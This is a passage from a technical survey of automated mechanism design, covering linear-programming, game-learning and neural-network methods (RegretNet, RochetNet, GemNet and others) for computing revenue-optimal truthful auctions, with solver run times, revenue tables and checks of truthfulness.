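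Using few slices can only make the computed revenue too low, because every solution of the linear version satisfies the original condition. Kolesnikov and colleagues prove that the relative error shrinks at least in proportion to slice width.

A grid of 40,000 points has 1.6 billion BIC constraints, one for each pair of true and false types. A constraint is redundant if another grid point lies on the line between the two types, but dropping the redundant ones still leaves almost a billion. The algorithm therefore starts with only the constraints between nearby points. These force $u$ to be convex along a limited set of directions, and earlier work by Adam Oberman implies that such a function is nearly convex in every direction. After each solution, the algorithm checks all the pairs for violated constraints, adds those it finds, and solves again until none remain.

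Gurobi finished the linear program for two bidders and two items in 83 minutes on a rented Amazon server with 64 virtual processors and 256 GB of memory. The run used 20 hours of processor time.

| Run | Problem | Standard | Types per bidder | Solver | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dütting and colleagues | 2 bidders, 3 items | DSIC | 125 | Gurobi | 69 hours |
| Dütting and colleagues | 2 bidders, 3 items | DSIC | 216 or more | Gurobi | unfinished after a week |
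| Kushnir and Michelson | 1 to 3 buyers, 1 object in 2 grades | BIC | 441 | GLOP | not reported |
| Kolesnikov and colleagues | 2 bidders, 2 items | BIC | 40,000 | Gurobi | 83 minutes |

The last run used the reduced form, which does not work for DSIC programs, so it is not evidence that those programs have become easier. A third item would make the reduced-form program harder to solve too, because a grid of 200 points in each of three directions has 8 million types. Even 34 points in each direction give about as many types as the two-item run.

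With values uniform on $[0,1]$, the optimal BIC auction for two bidders earns about 0.881, which is 5.7% more than the 0.833 from separate Myerson auctions. The gain is largest with two bidders and shrinks as more join. Every DSIC auction is also BIC, so no DSIC auction can earn more than about 0.881. Tuomas Sandholm and Anton Likhodedov had earlier searched among affine maximisers and found a DSIC auction that earns 0.862. The best DSIC revenue therefore lies between 0.862 and about 0.881, a range of about 2%.

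The solution also shows that a bidder can win the first item only if her value for it exceeds a minimum. When her value for the second item is below a certain level, this minimum varies with that value along a curve, and her probability of winning the first item jumps at the curve. A grid with five values per item would show almost none of this.

### Solvers for graphics processors

Standard algorithms for linear programs repeatedly solve large systems of equations, which takes a lot of memory and is hard to divide among many processors. First-order methods instead need only repeated multiplications of the table of constraint coefficients by a list of numbers, which graphics processors (GPUs) do very well. *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025) surveys these methods, and *Parameter Tuning with Generalization Guarantees for GPU-Accelerated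 Linear Programming* (2026) cites cuPDLPx and MPAX among the recent programs.

Nobody seems to have published a run of these solvers on a mechanism-design program. The benchmark with seven values per item would be a natural candidate, because its DSIC constraints fit on one GPU. There are 81 million of them with eight coefficients each, which take up about 8 GB at 12 bytes per coefficient.

Faster solvers would not help much with the full program. For two bidders and three items, the number of DSIC constraints grows as the ninth power of the number of values per item, so a solver that handled a thousand times as many constraints could go from five values to only about eleven. Methods that generate constraints only when needed have helped more because they make the program smaller.

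### The program as a game

Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Equilibria and Mechanisms via Learning in Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games*, replace the solver with two learning algorithms that play a zero-sum game. One player chooses a mechanism, and the other chooses lies for the agents. The first player's payoff is the designer's objective minus a penalty of $\lambda$ times the agents' gain from those lies.

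Suppose a buyer values an item at 1 or 3 with equal probability, so the best price is 3 and the best revenue is 1.5. If the seller instead makes both types buy at 3, she collects 3, but a buyer with value 1 would gain 2 by staying out. The expected gain is 1, so the seller's payoff is $3 - \lambda$. With $\lambda = 1$ her payoff is 2, which is more than the 1.5 she earns by satisfying the constraints. Once $\lambda$ is above 1.5, no mechanism that breaks the constraints does better than 1.5. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a threshold exists in general, and that above it the game has the same optimal mechanisms as the linear program.

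Each player repeatedly adjusts its strategy in response to the other, using algorithms like those researchers use for poker. The average of the designer's strategies converges to an optimal mechanism. The guaranteed error is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of rounds, or to the square root in a refined version, so an answer ten times as accurate may take 10,000 or 100 times as many rounds, respectively. The method therefore suits rough answers better than precise ones.

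They compared the method with linear programming on 23 standard test games, including small versions of poker and Battleship, with a time limit of one hour and a target error of 1% of the range of payoffs. In the version closest to mechanism design, where players report their information to a mediator who then advises them, the linear program finished 12 games and the learning method finished 17. The learning times are somewhat favorable because they are the best over several settings of the algorithm, but in several games the learning method was more than 20 times faster.

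Zhang and colleagues also designed an auction that runs over two rounds. Two bidders each have a budget of 1 and draw a new value from 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 in each round. After 10,000 learning iterations, the mechanism earned more than any of the second-price auctions they tried. It gives an item away 8% of the time, which can make bidders willing to spend their budgets earlier. They don't report how long a linear program would take for this auction.

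For a four-round auction too large for this method, they used neural networks as the players. This required a different penalty, because a large $\lambda$ makes the payoffs vary too widely for the networks to learn accurately. They fixed a revenue target and asked whether any mechanism meets it without giving agents a reason to lie, then repeated this for higher and lower targets. The mechanism they found earned about 1.1, while no second-price auction earned more than 1. These numbers are approximate because the networks may not have found the best lies.

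### What a solver's tolerance means for truthfulness

Solvers work with rounded numbers and typically accept a constraint that fails by up to a millionth. If the program contains every DSIC constraint, a bidder whose value is on the grid can gain at most about a millionth by lying. The average regret in the benchmark was 0.019, or 19,000 times as much, so practically all of it came from the grid.

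The tolerance matters more when the designer includes only the constraints between neighbouring types, because small violations add up if an agent reports a type far from its true one. Kushnir and Michelson, and Kolesnikov and colleagues, prevent this with a final check over all pairs of types.

The units of a constraint also affect the accuracy of the solution. On the 200 by 200 grid, each type has probability 1/40,000, and the last constraint of the matching problem multiplies the winning probability by that number. An error of one millionth in the constraint would therefore mean an error of 0.04 in the winning probability. Solvers usually rescale constraints to limit such effects, but it is safer to check the solution in its original units.

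First-order solvers usually stop when the combined violation of all constraints is small relative to the constants in those constraints. In the 69-hour benchmark, these constants are a 1 for each of the 46,875 supply constraints. At a relative tolerance of 0.0001, which is common for quick runs, the combined violation may be about 0.02. In the worst case, all of it comes from one lie, and a bidder could then gain as much from solver error as she gains on average from the grid.

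In the game approach, if the designer's strategy is within $\delta$ of the best payoff, the agents' total gain from lying is at most $\delta/(\lambda - \lambda^*)$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty and $\lambda^*$ is the threshold penalty. For the two-round auction, Zhang and colleagues used $\lambda = 25$ and stopped at a gap of 0.00042. If a penalty of 12.5 would have been enough, the total gain is at most about 0.00003.

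Under BIC, a designer can also use the method of Conitzer and colleagues to repair a mechanism that leaves agents a small gain from lying, but the method's guarantee weakens on fine grids. With 80,000 types in total and a gain from lying of a millionth, the repair may reduce revenue by up to 0.08, more than the 0.047 that the optimal auction earns over selling the items separately.

Kolesnikov and colleagues instead extend the convex function from the grid to all values by taking the highest of the planes through the grid points. The result is convex, so the auction it defines is exactly truthful for every type. However, the auction may allocate slightly more of an item than there is. They prove that this excess vanishes as the grid gets finer, but don't bound it for a particular grid. A seller who found an excess of at most 1% could cut all winning probabilities and payments by 1%, which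 keeps the auction truthful and costs her 1% of the revenue.

### Use outside research

Computed mechanisms have so far served mainly as evidence for researchers. For example, in *No Screening is More Efficient with Multiple Objects*, Noda and Okada (2024) study how to allocate things like vaccine appointments when people compete through wasteful effort, such as refreshing a booking page. As a benchmark for simpler rules, they used the neural method of Dütting and colleagues to approximate the best possible mechanism for small markets with twice as many people as slots. In one such setting with at least six different slots, letting people choose in a fixed order did about as well as the computed optimum. This finding and their theoretical results led them to propose a system in which people register, receive invitations in a set order and then pick a slot.

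The 2025 overview of GPU methods cites field experiments by Haihao Lu and Luyang Zhang on linear programs that rank sponsored listings. Ranking decides who gets which position, but an auction must also set payments.

In their March 2025 survey, Curry and colleagues knew of no important mechanism in use that came from very general automated methods, though they consider the potential large. They contrast this with Yahoo, where optimising a single parameter of its advertising auctions raised revenue by millions of dollars. Tuning one parameter of an existing auction requires no list of type profiles and no grid, and the company can compare the results with its current revenue.

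## Mechanisms found by training neural networks

Linear programs store a separate answer for every type profile. A neural network replaces that table with one formula that computes allocation probabilities and payments from the bids. Its behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called *parameters*. For three bidders and ten items, one network that Dütting and colleagues tried has about 90,000 parameters. With five possible values per item, a table for the same auction would need entries for about $10^{21}$ profiles.

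Training repeats three steps many thousands of times:

1. Draw some type profiles at random from the distribution.
2. Compute the revenue that the current network earns on them.
3. Work out how a small change in each parameter would affect that revenue, and move every parameter slightly in the direction that raises it.

The designer never lists the type space, and values can be continuous. An average over 10,000 random profiles is about as reliable for ten items as for two.

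Unlike solving a linear program, training can settle on a mechanism that no small change improves, even though a very different one would earn more. Training also doesn't produce a dual certificate, and the designer needs another way to make bidders report honestly.

### RegretNet: a penalty for profitable lies

*RegretNet*, the first of Dütting and colleagues' designs, handles any number of bidders. One network sets the allocation. For each item, it scores each bidder and the option of keeping the item, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so the seller never promises more than she has. A second network sets each bidder's payment as a fraction, between 0 and 1, of the value they reported for what they get, so an honest bidder never loses by taking part.

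Nothing in this design prevents lies, so the training penalises them. The *regret* of bidder $i$ is the most she could gain by misreporting, averaged over type profiles:

$$\text{rgt}_i = \mathbb{E}_v\Bigl[\max_{v_i'} u_i\bigl(v_i; (v_i', v_{-i})\bigr) - u_i\bigl(v_i; (v_i, v_{-i})\bigr)\Bigr].$$

Here $u_i(v_i; \cdot)$ is bidder $i$'s utility from the reports listed after the semicolon when her true values are $v_i$. Every bidder's regret is zero only if the auction is DSIC, except on a set of profiles with probability zero.

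To estimate regret, the algorithm searches for each bidder's most profitable false report at each sampled profile, starting from an arbitrary report and improving it in 25 small steps. It then adjusts the network's parameters to raise revenue minus a weighted penalty for regret, and increases the weight as long as regret remains. Dütting and colleagues trained on 640,000 profiles and tested on 10,000 new ones. They proved that the gap between regret on the training sample and true average regret shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, assuming the algorithm has found the most profitable false reports on the sample.

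They first tested the method on five problems with one buyer, two items and a known optimum:

| Buyer | Values | Optimum | RegretNet | RochetNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Both uniform on $[0,1]$ | 0.550 | 0.554 | 0.550 |
| Additive | Uniform on $[4,16]$ and on $[4,7]$ | 9.781 | 9.734 | 9.779 |
| Additive | Uniform on a triangle | 0.388 | 0.392 | 0.388 |
| Wants one item | Both uniform on $[0,1]$ | 0.384 | 0.384 | 0.384 |
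| Wants one item | Both uniform on $[2,3]$ | 2.137 | 2.137 | 2.136 |

RegretNet's regret was below 0.001 in each case. No truthful mechanism can earn more than the optimum, so revenue of 0.554 against an optimum of 0.550 suggests that the buyer could gain by lying, which is how Dütting and colleagues explain it. Part of the excess could also be sampling error, since an average over 10,000 profiles is typically off by about 0.004 here.

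On the benchmark with two bidders and three items, the linear program took 69 hours and RegretNet took about 9. Dütting and colleagues also trained it on settings with up to five bidders and ten items, and these runs took less than 13 hours. In all the large runs, the network earned more than separate Myerson auctions for each item and more than a Myerson auction of the whole bundle. With one buyer and ten items, however, the margin was tiny: RegretNet earned 3.461 and a single price for the bundle earned 3.457.

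### RochetNet: a menu for one buyer

With one buyer, a network can be truthful by construction. *RochetNet*, also by Dütting and colleagues, represents the buyer's convex utility function as the highest of 1,000 planes and zero:

$$u(v) = \max\Bigl\{0,\; \max_k \Bigl(\sum_j x_{kj}\, v_j - p_k\Bigr)\Bigr\}.$$

Each plane $k$ is a menu option that offers item $j$ with probability $x_{kj}$ at price $p_k$, and training adjusts the probabilities and prices. The buyer gets her favourite option, so she has no reason to lie at any stage of training.

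The buyer's choice jumps from one option to another as prices change, which makes it hard to tell how a small change affects revenue. During training, the algorithm therefore spreads her choice over several options, with most of the weight on the best ones. After training, she picks the best option.

In the five tests, RochetNet came within 0.002 of the optimum, and each run took less than ten minutes. It has no regret, so its revenue is a lower bound on what the seller can earn. It doesn't extend directly to several bidders, because their favourite options may include the same item.

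### Affine maximisers: truthful but restricted

One family of mechanisms is truthful for any number of bidders. An affine maximiser gives each bidder $i$ a positive weight $w_i$ and each allocation $a$ a bonus $\lambda(a)$, and chooses the allocation $a^*$ with the highest score

$$\sum_i w_i\, v_i(a) + \lambda(a).$$

Bidder $i$ pays the amount by which her presence lowers the rest of the score, divided by her weight:

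$$p_i = \frac{1}{w_i}\Bigl[\max_a \Bigl(\sum_{k \ne i} w_k v_k(a) + \lambda(a)\Bigr) - \Bigl(\sum_{k \ne i} w_k v_k(a^*) + \lambda(a^*)\Bigr)\Bigr].$$

Her utility is then the winning score divided by $w_i$, minus a term she can't influence. Honest reporting makes the mechanism choose the allocation that maximizes this score, so it is best for her whatever the weights and bonuses. A designer can therefore train a network to choose them without worrying about regret. AMenuNet, which Zhijian Duan and co-authors published in 2023, also learns which allocations to consider.

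Affine maximisers leave out some optimal auctions, even for one item. Suppose bidder 1's value is uniform on $[0,1]$ and bidder 2's has density $2t$ on $[0,1]$. Their virtual values are $2v_1 - 1$ and $(3v_2^2 - 1)/(2v_2)$. Myerson's auction sells to the bidder with the higher virtual value, if it is positive, so the border between the value profiles where bidder 1 wins and those where bidder 2 wins is a curve. An affine maximiser compares $w_1 v_1 + \lambda_1$ with $w_2 v_2 + \lambda_2$, so its border is a straight line.

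How much revenue AMenuNet loses depends on the distribution of values. For two bidders and two items with values uniform on $[0,1]$, AMenuNet earns 0.863, and the best truthful auction found so far earns about 0.878. With independent values of 3 (probability 0.3) or 7 (probability 0.7), AMenuNet earns 10.29 and the optimum is 12.74.

### GemNet: menus for several bidders

*GemNet* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2024) is the first neural method that is exactly truthful for several bidders without restricting the search to a special family of mechanisms. It generalises RochetNet by giving each bidder a menu that depends only on the others' bids. Any such menus define a truthful auction if the bidders' favourite options together never allocate more of an item than is available.

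For each bidder, the networks take the other bidders' values as input and produce a menu of a few hundred options, each with a price and a probability of getting each item. Every menu also includes the option of getting no items and paying nothing.

Training raises revenue and penalises over-allocation, which happens when the bidders' favourite options together promise more than one unit of an item. The algorithm doesn't have to search for lies that would benefit a bidder, so training for three bidders and two items takes about 15 minutes. A small amount of over-allocation usually remains.

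**Price correction.** With two bidders, fixing bidder 2's values at a grid point fixes bidder 1's menu. For each grid value of bidder 1, bidder 2's favourite option is also known, which determines which of bidder 1's options are compatible with it. An integer program then searches for the smallest price changes that make bidder 1 prefer some compatible option to every incompatible one by at least a safety margin.

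For example, suppose bidder 2 gets item 1. Bidder 1 would gain 0.30 from buying both items and 0.27 from buying only item 2. With a margin of 0.02, the price of both items has to rise by 0.05, unless the price of item 2 falls. A solution always exists, since the program can raise prices until bidder 1 buys nothing. Correcting one menu is enough with two bidders, but with more, the method corrects the menus one after another.

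**From the grid to all types.** In the actual auction, each bidder faces the network's menu with the price changes from the grid point nearest to the others' bids. This could go wrong between grid points if the menus changed abruptly. Wang and colleagues therefore rescale the layers of the network, which limits how fast its outputs can change. Let $L_a$ be the limit for probabilities, $L_p$ the limit for prices and $\varepsilon$ the grid spacing. For $m$ items with values up to 1, they set the margin to

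$$\varepsilon + \varepsilon L_p + m\varepsilon L_a\Bigl(1 + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\Bigr).$$

No option's utility changes by more than half the margin within half a grid step, so a bidder's favourite option stays the same. The seller also holds back a small share of each item to cover changes in the probabilities.

The first term of the margin looks too small for additive bidders with many items. It allows an option's value to change by $\varepsilon/2$, but the value of a bundle of three items can change by $3\varepsilon/2$ if all three item values move together. The margin is enough for two items because only the difference between two options matters. With three or more items, it may have to be larger, which would reduce revenue somewhat.

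### What the correction costs

For two bidders and two items, with a grid of 100 by 100 points for each bidder, the correction requires 10,000 integer programs. Each has about 3.6 million constraints and 550,000 yes-or-no variables, and takes 2.7 hours on average, for a total of about three years. Wang and colleagues cut this to about an hour with four shortcuts:

- They skip the 65% of grid points where the menus are already compatible.
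- They keep the bidder's original choice at most of her grid values, which removes the yes-or-no variables there.
- They ignore options that would leave her worse off than buying nothing, typically more than 99% of the menu.
- They use a coarser grid where the menus change slowly.

All four depend on training having already come close to a valid auction.

The number of programs still grows exponentially, because there is one for each grid point of the other bidders' values. With 100 values per item, the grid has 100 million points for three bidders and two items, and 10 billion for two bidders and five items. GemNet trains without a table of types, but its correction stage uses a grid. Wang and colleagues' largest tests had either eight bidders and two items with two possible values each, or two bidders and ten items, with each bidder wanting only one item.

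These are the revenues they report for additive bidders with values uniform on $[0,1]$:

| Bidders | Items | Separate Myerson auctions | AMenuNet | GemNet | RegretNet type | Regret of RegretNet type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.833 | 0.863 | 0.878 | 0.908 | 0.0005 |
| 2 | 5 | 2.083 | 2.277 | 2.310 | 2.437 | 0.0015 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.592 | 1.632 | 1.675 | 1.681 | 0.0018 |
| 3 | 5 | 2.657 | 2.801 | 3.124 | 2.651 | 0.0110 |

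"RegretNet type" is the better of RegretNet and a later version, RegretFormer. GemNet beats the other truthful methods in every row, but its result in the last row, for three bidders and five items, is suspicious. Its revenue there is 18% higher than from separate auctions. The gain is only 5% with three bidders and three items. With two bidders and five items it is 11%, and adding a bidder should make the gain smaller because there is more competition.

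In 2017 Andrew Yao solved the problem of two items with two possible values for any number of bidders. GemNet's revenue agreed with his formula to within about 0.01% in all seven cases that Wang and colleagues tried. In the case with values 3 and 7, training found the right allocation but the wrong prices, and the price correction raised revenue from 12.708 to the optimal 12.740.

### How far from the optimum?

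The revenue of an exactly truthful auction is a lower bound on the optimal revenue. An upper bound shows how much better another auction could be. Jiang and colleagues trained a network to find one by solving the dual problem, in which types pass flow to the types they might imitate. Given the other bidders' values, the network outputs the share of each type's flow that goes to each other type and the share that leaves through the option of not taking part. Some flow always leaves, so a system of linear equations determines a unique balanced flow. Every setting of the network's parameters therefore gives a valid upper bound, and training serves only to tighten it.

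This works on a grid that rounds values up, which inflates revenue. For uniform values, Jiang and colleagues extend the flow to continuous types by linking each point in a grid cell to the points in the same position in other cells. Linked types differ by the same amounts as on the grid, and the continuous values are no higher than the grid values, so the bound stays valid and gets tighter.

For two bidders and two items, they could solve the linear program with up to ten values per item, but not with twelve. With ten values, the optimal revenue on the grid was 1.021, far above what any truthful auction for continuous values can earn. Their network handled 50 values per item and gave an upper bound of 0.892. They put GemNet's revenue at 0.876, which is within 1.8% of the optimum. For three bidders and two items, GemNet earns 1.079 and the bound is 1.120, a gap of 3.7%.

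Some of these gaps probably come from the bounds. For one buyer and two uniform items, the same method with a finer grid gives a bound of 0.552, although the optimum is 0.549. For two bidders, the computed BIC optimum of about 0.881 suggests that GemNet is within about 0.6% of the best DSIC revenue, but that figure is a numerical estimate, not a proven bound. For non-uniform distributions, Jiang and colleagues must add a correction to the grid bound, and this correction is large on coarse grids.

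The bound also shows that RegretNet's revenue can be misleading. The 0.908 in the table is at least 0.016 more than any truthful auction can earn, yet the measured regret was only 0.0005 per bidder. In another test, Wang and colleagues sold one item to three bidders whose values were uniform between 0 and 3 with probability 3/4, and between 3 and 8 otherwise. The RegretNet-type auction earned 2.53, 7% more than Myerson's optimum of 2.37, with a regret of 0.008.

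Allowing a small regret can raise revenue a lot. In the earlier grid menu example, assigning the buyer the item priced at 0.90 instead of the one at 0.10 earns 0.80 more from her and gives her a regret of only 0.006.

Average regret can also be small when a few rare types gain a lot by lying. If one type in a thousand can gain 0.5 and the rest gain nothing, the average regret is 0.0005. The measured regret may also be too low, because a step-by-step search can miss the best lie. Dütting and colleagues tried 1,000 random starting points per bidder and profile in their final tests, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

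As with grid auctions, the known repairs remove such gains only under BIC.

### Checking truthfulness without a grid

A single-item auction without lotteries is truthful if a winner would still win with any higher bid and pays the lowest bid that would have won. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (Guo, Liu and Conitzer, 2026) checks this condition for all continuous bids at once.

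Each node in their networks outputs the larger of its input and zero, which an integer program can describe exactly with one binary variable. Each program searches for a set of bids at which bidder $i$ wins but, if she bid more, would lose to bidder $j$ or the seller would keep the item. If no program finds such bids, the auction is truthful for all bids. The check takes $n^2$ programs for $n$ bidders, or 25 for five bidders.

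They aim to find the optimal way to sell one item without lotteries to bidders with correlated values, a problem that is NP-hard for three or more bidders. They start from the *marginal profit*, a version of the virtual value that takes the other bids into account and is never negative. Selling to the bidder with the highest marginal profit would earn at least as much as any truthful auction, but this rule is usually not truthful itself.

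Guo and colleagues train a network with only two layers of 20 nodes to imitate the rule. The network is too small to copy the finer details that cause most of the violations, so the result is often truthful. If it isn't, they retrain the network from a new starting point or on the violations that the integer program found. As a last resort, they correct the outcome during the auction, using more integer programs to find the highest bid at which the apparent winner would lose. She gets the item only if she bids more than that.

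They tested the method on 65 distributions. For the randomly generated and hand-made ones, its average shortfall from the upper bound was:

| Bidders | New method | RegretNet, made truthful | Second-price auction with the best minimum price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.26% | 2.7% | 4.2% |
| 3 | 0.36% | 3.6% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 0.87% | 2.8% | 2.4% |

The true shortfall is even smaller, because the upper bound is usually unattainable. On three distributions built from real bids, the method fell 2% short and the second-price auction 22%. One of these distributions was built from only 13 eBay auctions, so it is weak evidence about eBay bidders in general. The method also requires the exact distribution, whereas RegretNet needs only samples.

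Guo and colleagues made RegretNet truthful by discarding its payment network and verifying its allocation network, which had two layers of 50 nodes. Verification took 21 to 100 minutes for the ten auctions with five bidders. With five bidders, the truthful version did slightly worse than a second-price auction. Guo and colleagues trained RegretNet for no more steps than their own method, and more training might have helped.

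A network that is truthful by construction needs no verification, but it may be unable to represent the best auctions. In MyersonNet, another design by Dütting and colleagues, each bidder has a score that rises with her own bid, and the highest score wins. Guo and colleagues give an example, much like the broker's, in which this design loses revenue. Bidder 1 values the item at 1 or 0.5 with equal probability, and bidder 2's value is 0 in the first case and slightly positive in the second. A seller who uses bidder 2's bid to set bidder 1's price earns 0.75 on average. In MyersonNet, a higher bid from bidder 2 can never lower the price for bidder 1, so the seller earns at most about 0.5.

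The verification method also works for several identical units when each bidder wants only one. With several different items, checking that higher bids keep winning isn't enough, because a bidder can misreport a combination of values.

### Values for whole bundles

When bidders have a separate value for every bundle, RegretNet needs an output for each bidder and bundle, or 1,023 per bidder with ten items. Dütting and colleagues tested this only with two items and two bidders. In one test, each bidder's value for the pair was up to 1 above or below the sum of their values for the two items. RegretNet earned revenue of 2.871, with regret below 0.001, while the best affine maximiser from an earlier search earned 2.765.

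The network may also produce a lottery that the seller can't carry out, even though it makes sure that the probabilities for each item and for each bidder add up to at most 1. Suppose bidder 1 should get either item 1 or item 2, with probability 1/2 each, and bidder 2 should get both items with probability 1/2. All the sums are at most 1, but bidder 1 always gets one of the items, so bidder 2 can never get both.

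*Advancing Differentiable Economics* (2025) proposes a network for this kind of auction and warns that lotteries over indivisible items can be hard to carry out at scale. It is not known whether the network's design can represent the optimal auction. According to *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms* (2026), researchers have since extended truthful menus to large numbers of bundles. That paper changes the internal features of trained auction networks and measures the effect on allocations, payments and incentives to lie. This can help explain how a network reaches its decisions, but it doesn't prove that the auction is truthful.
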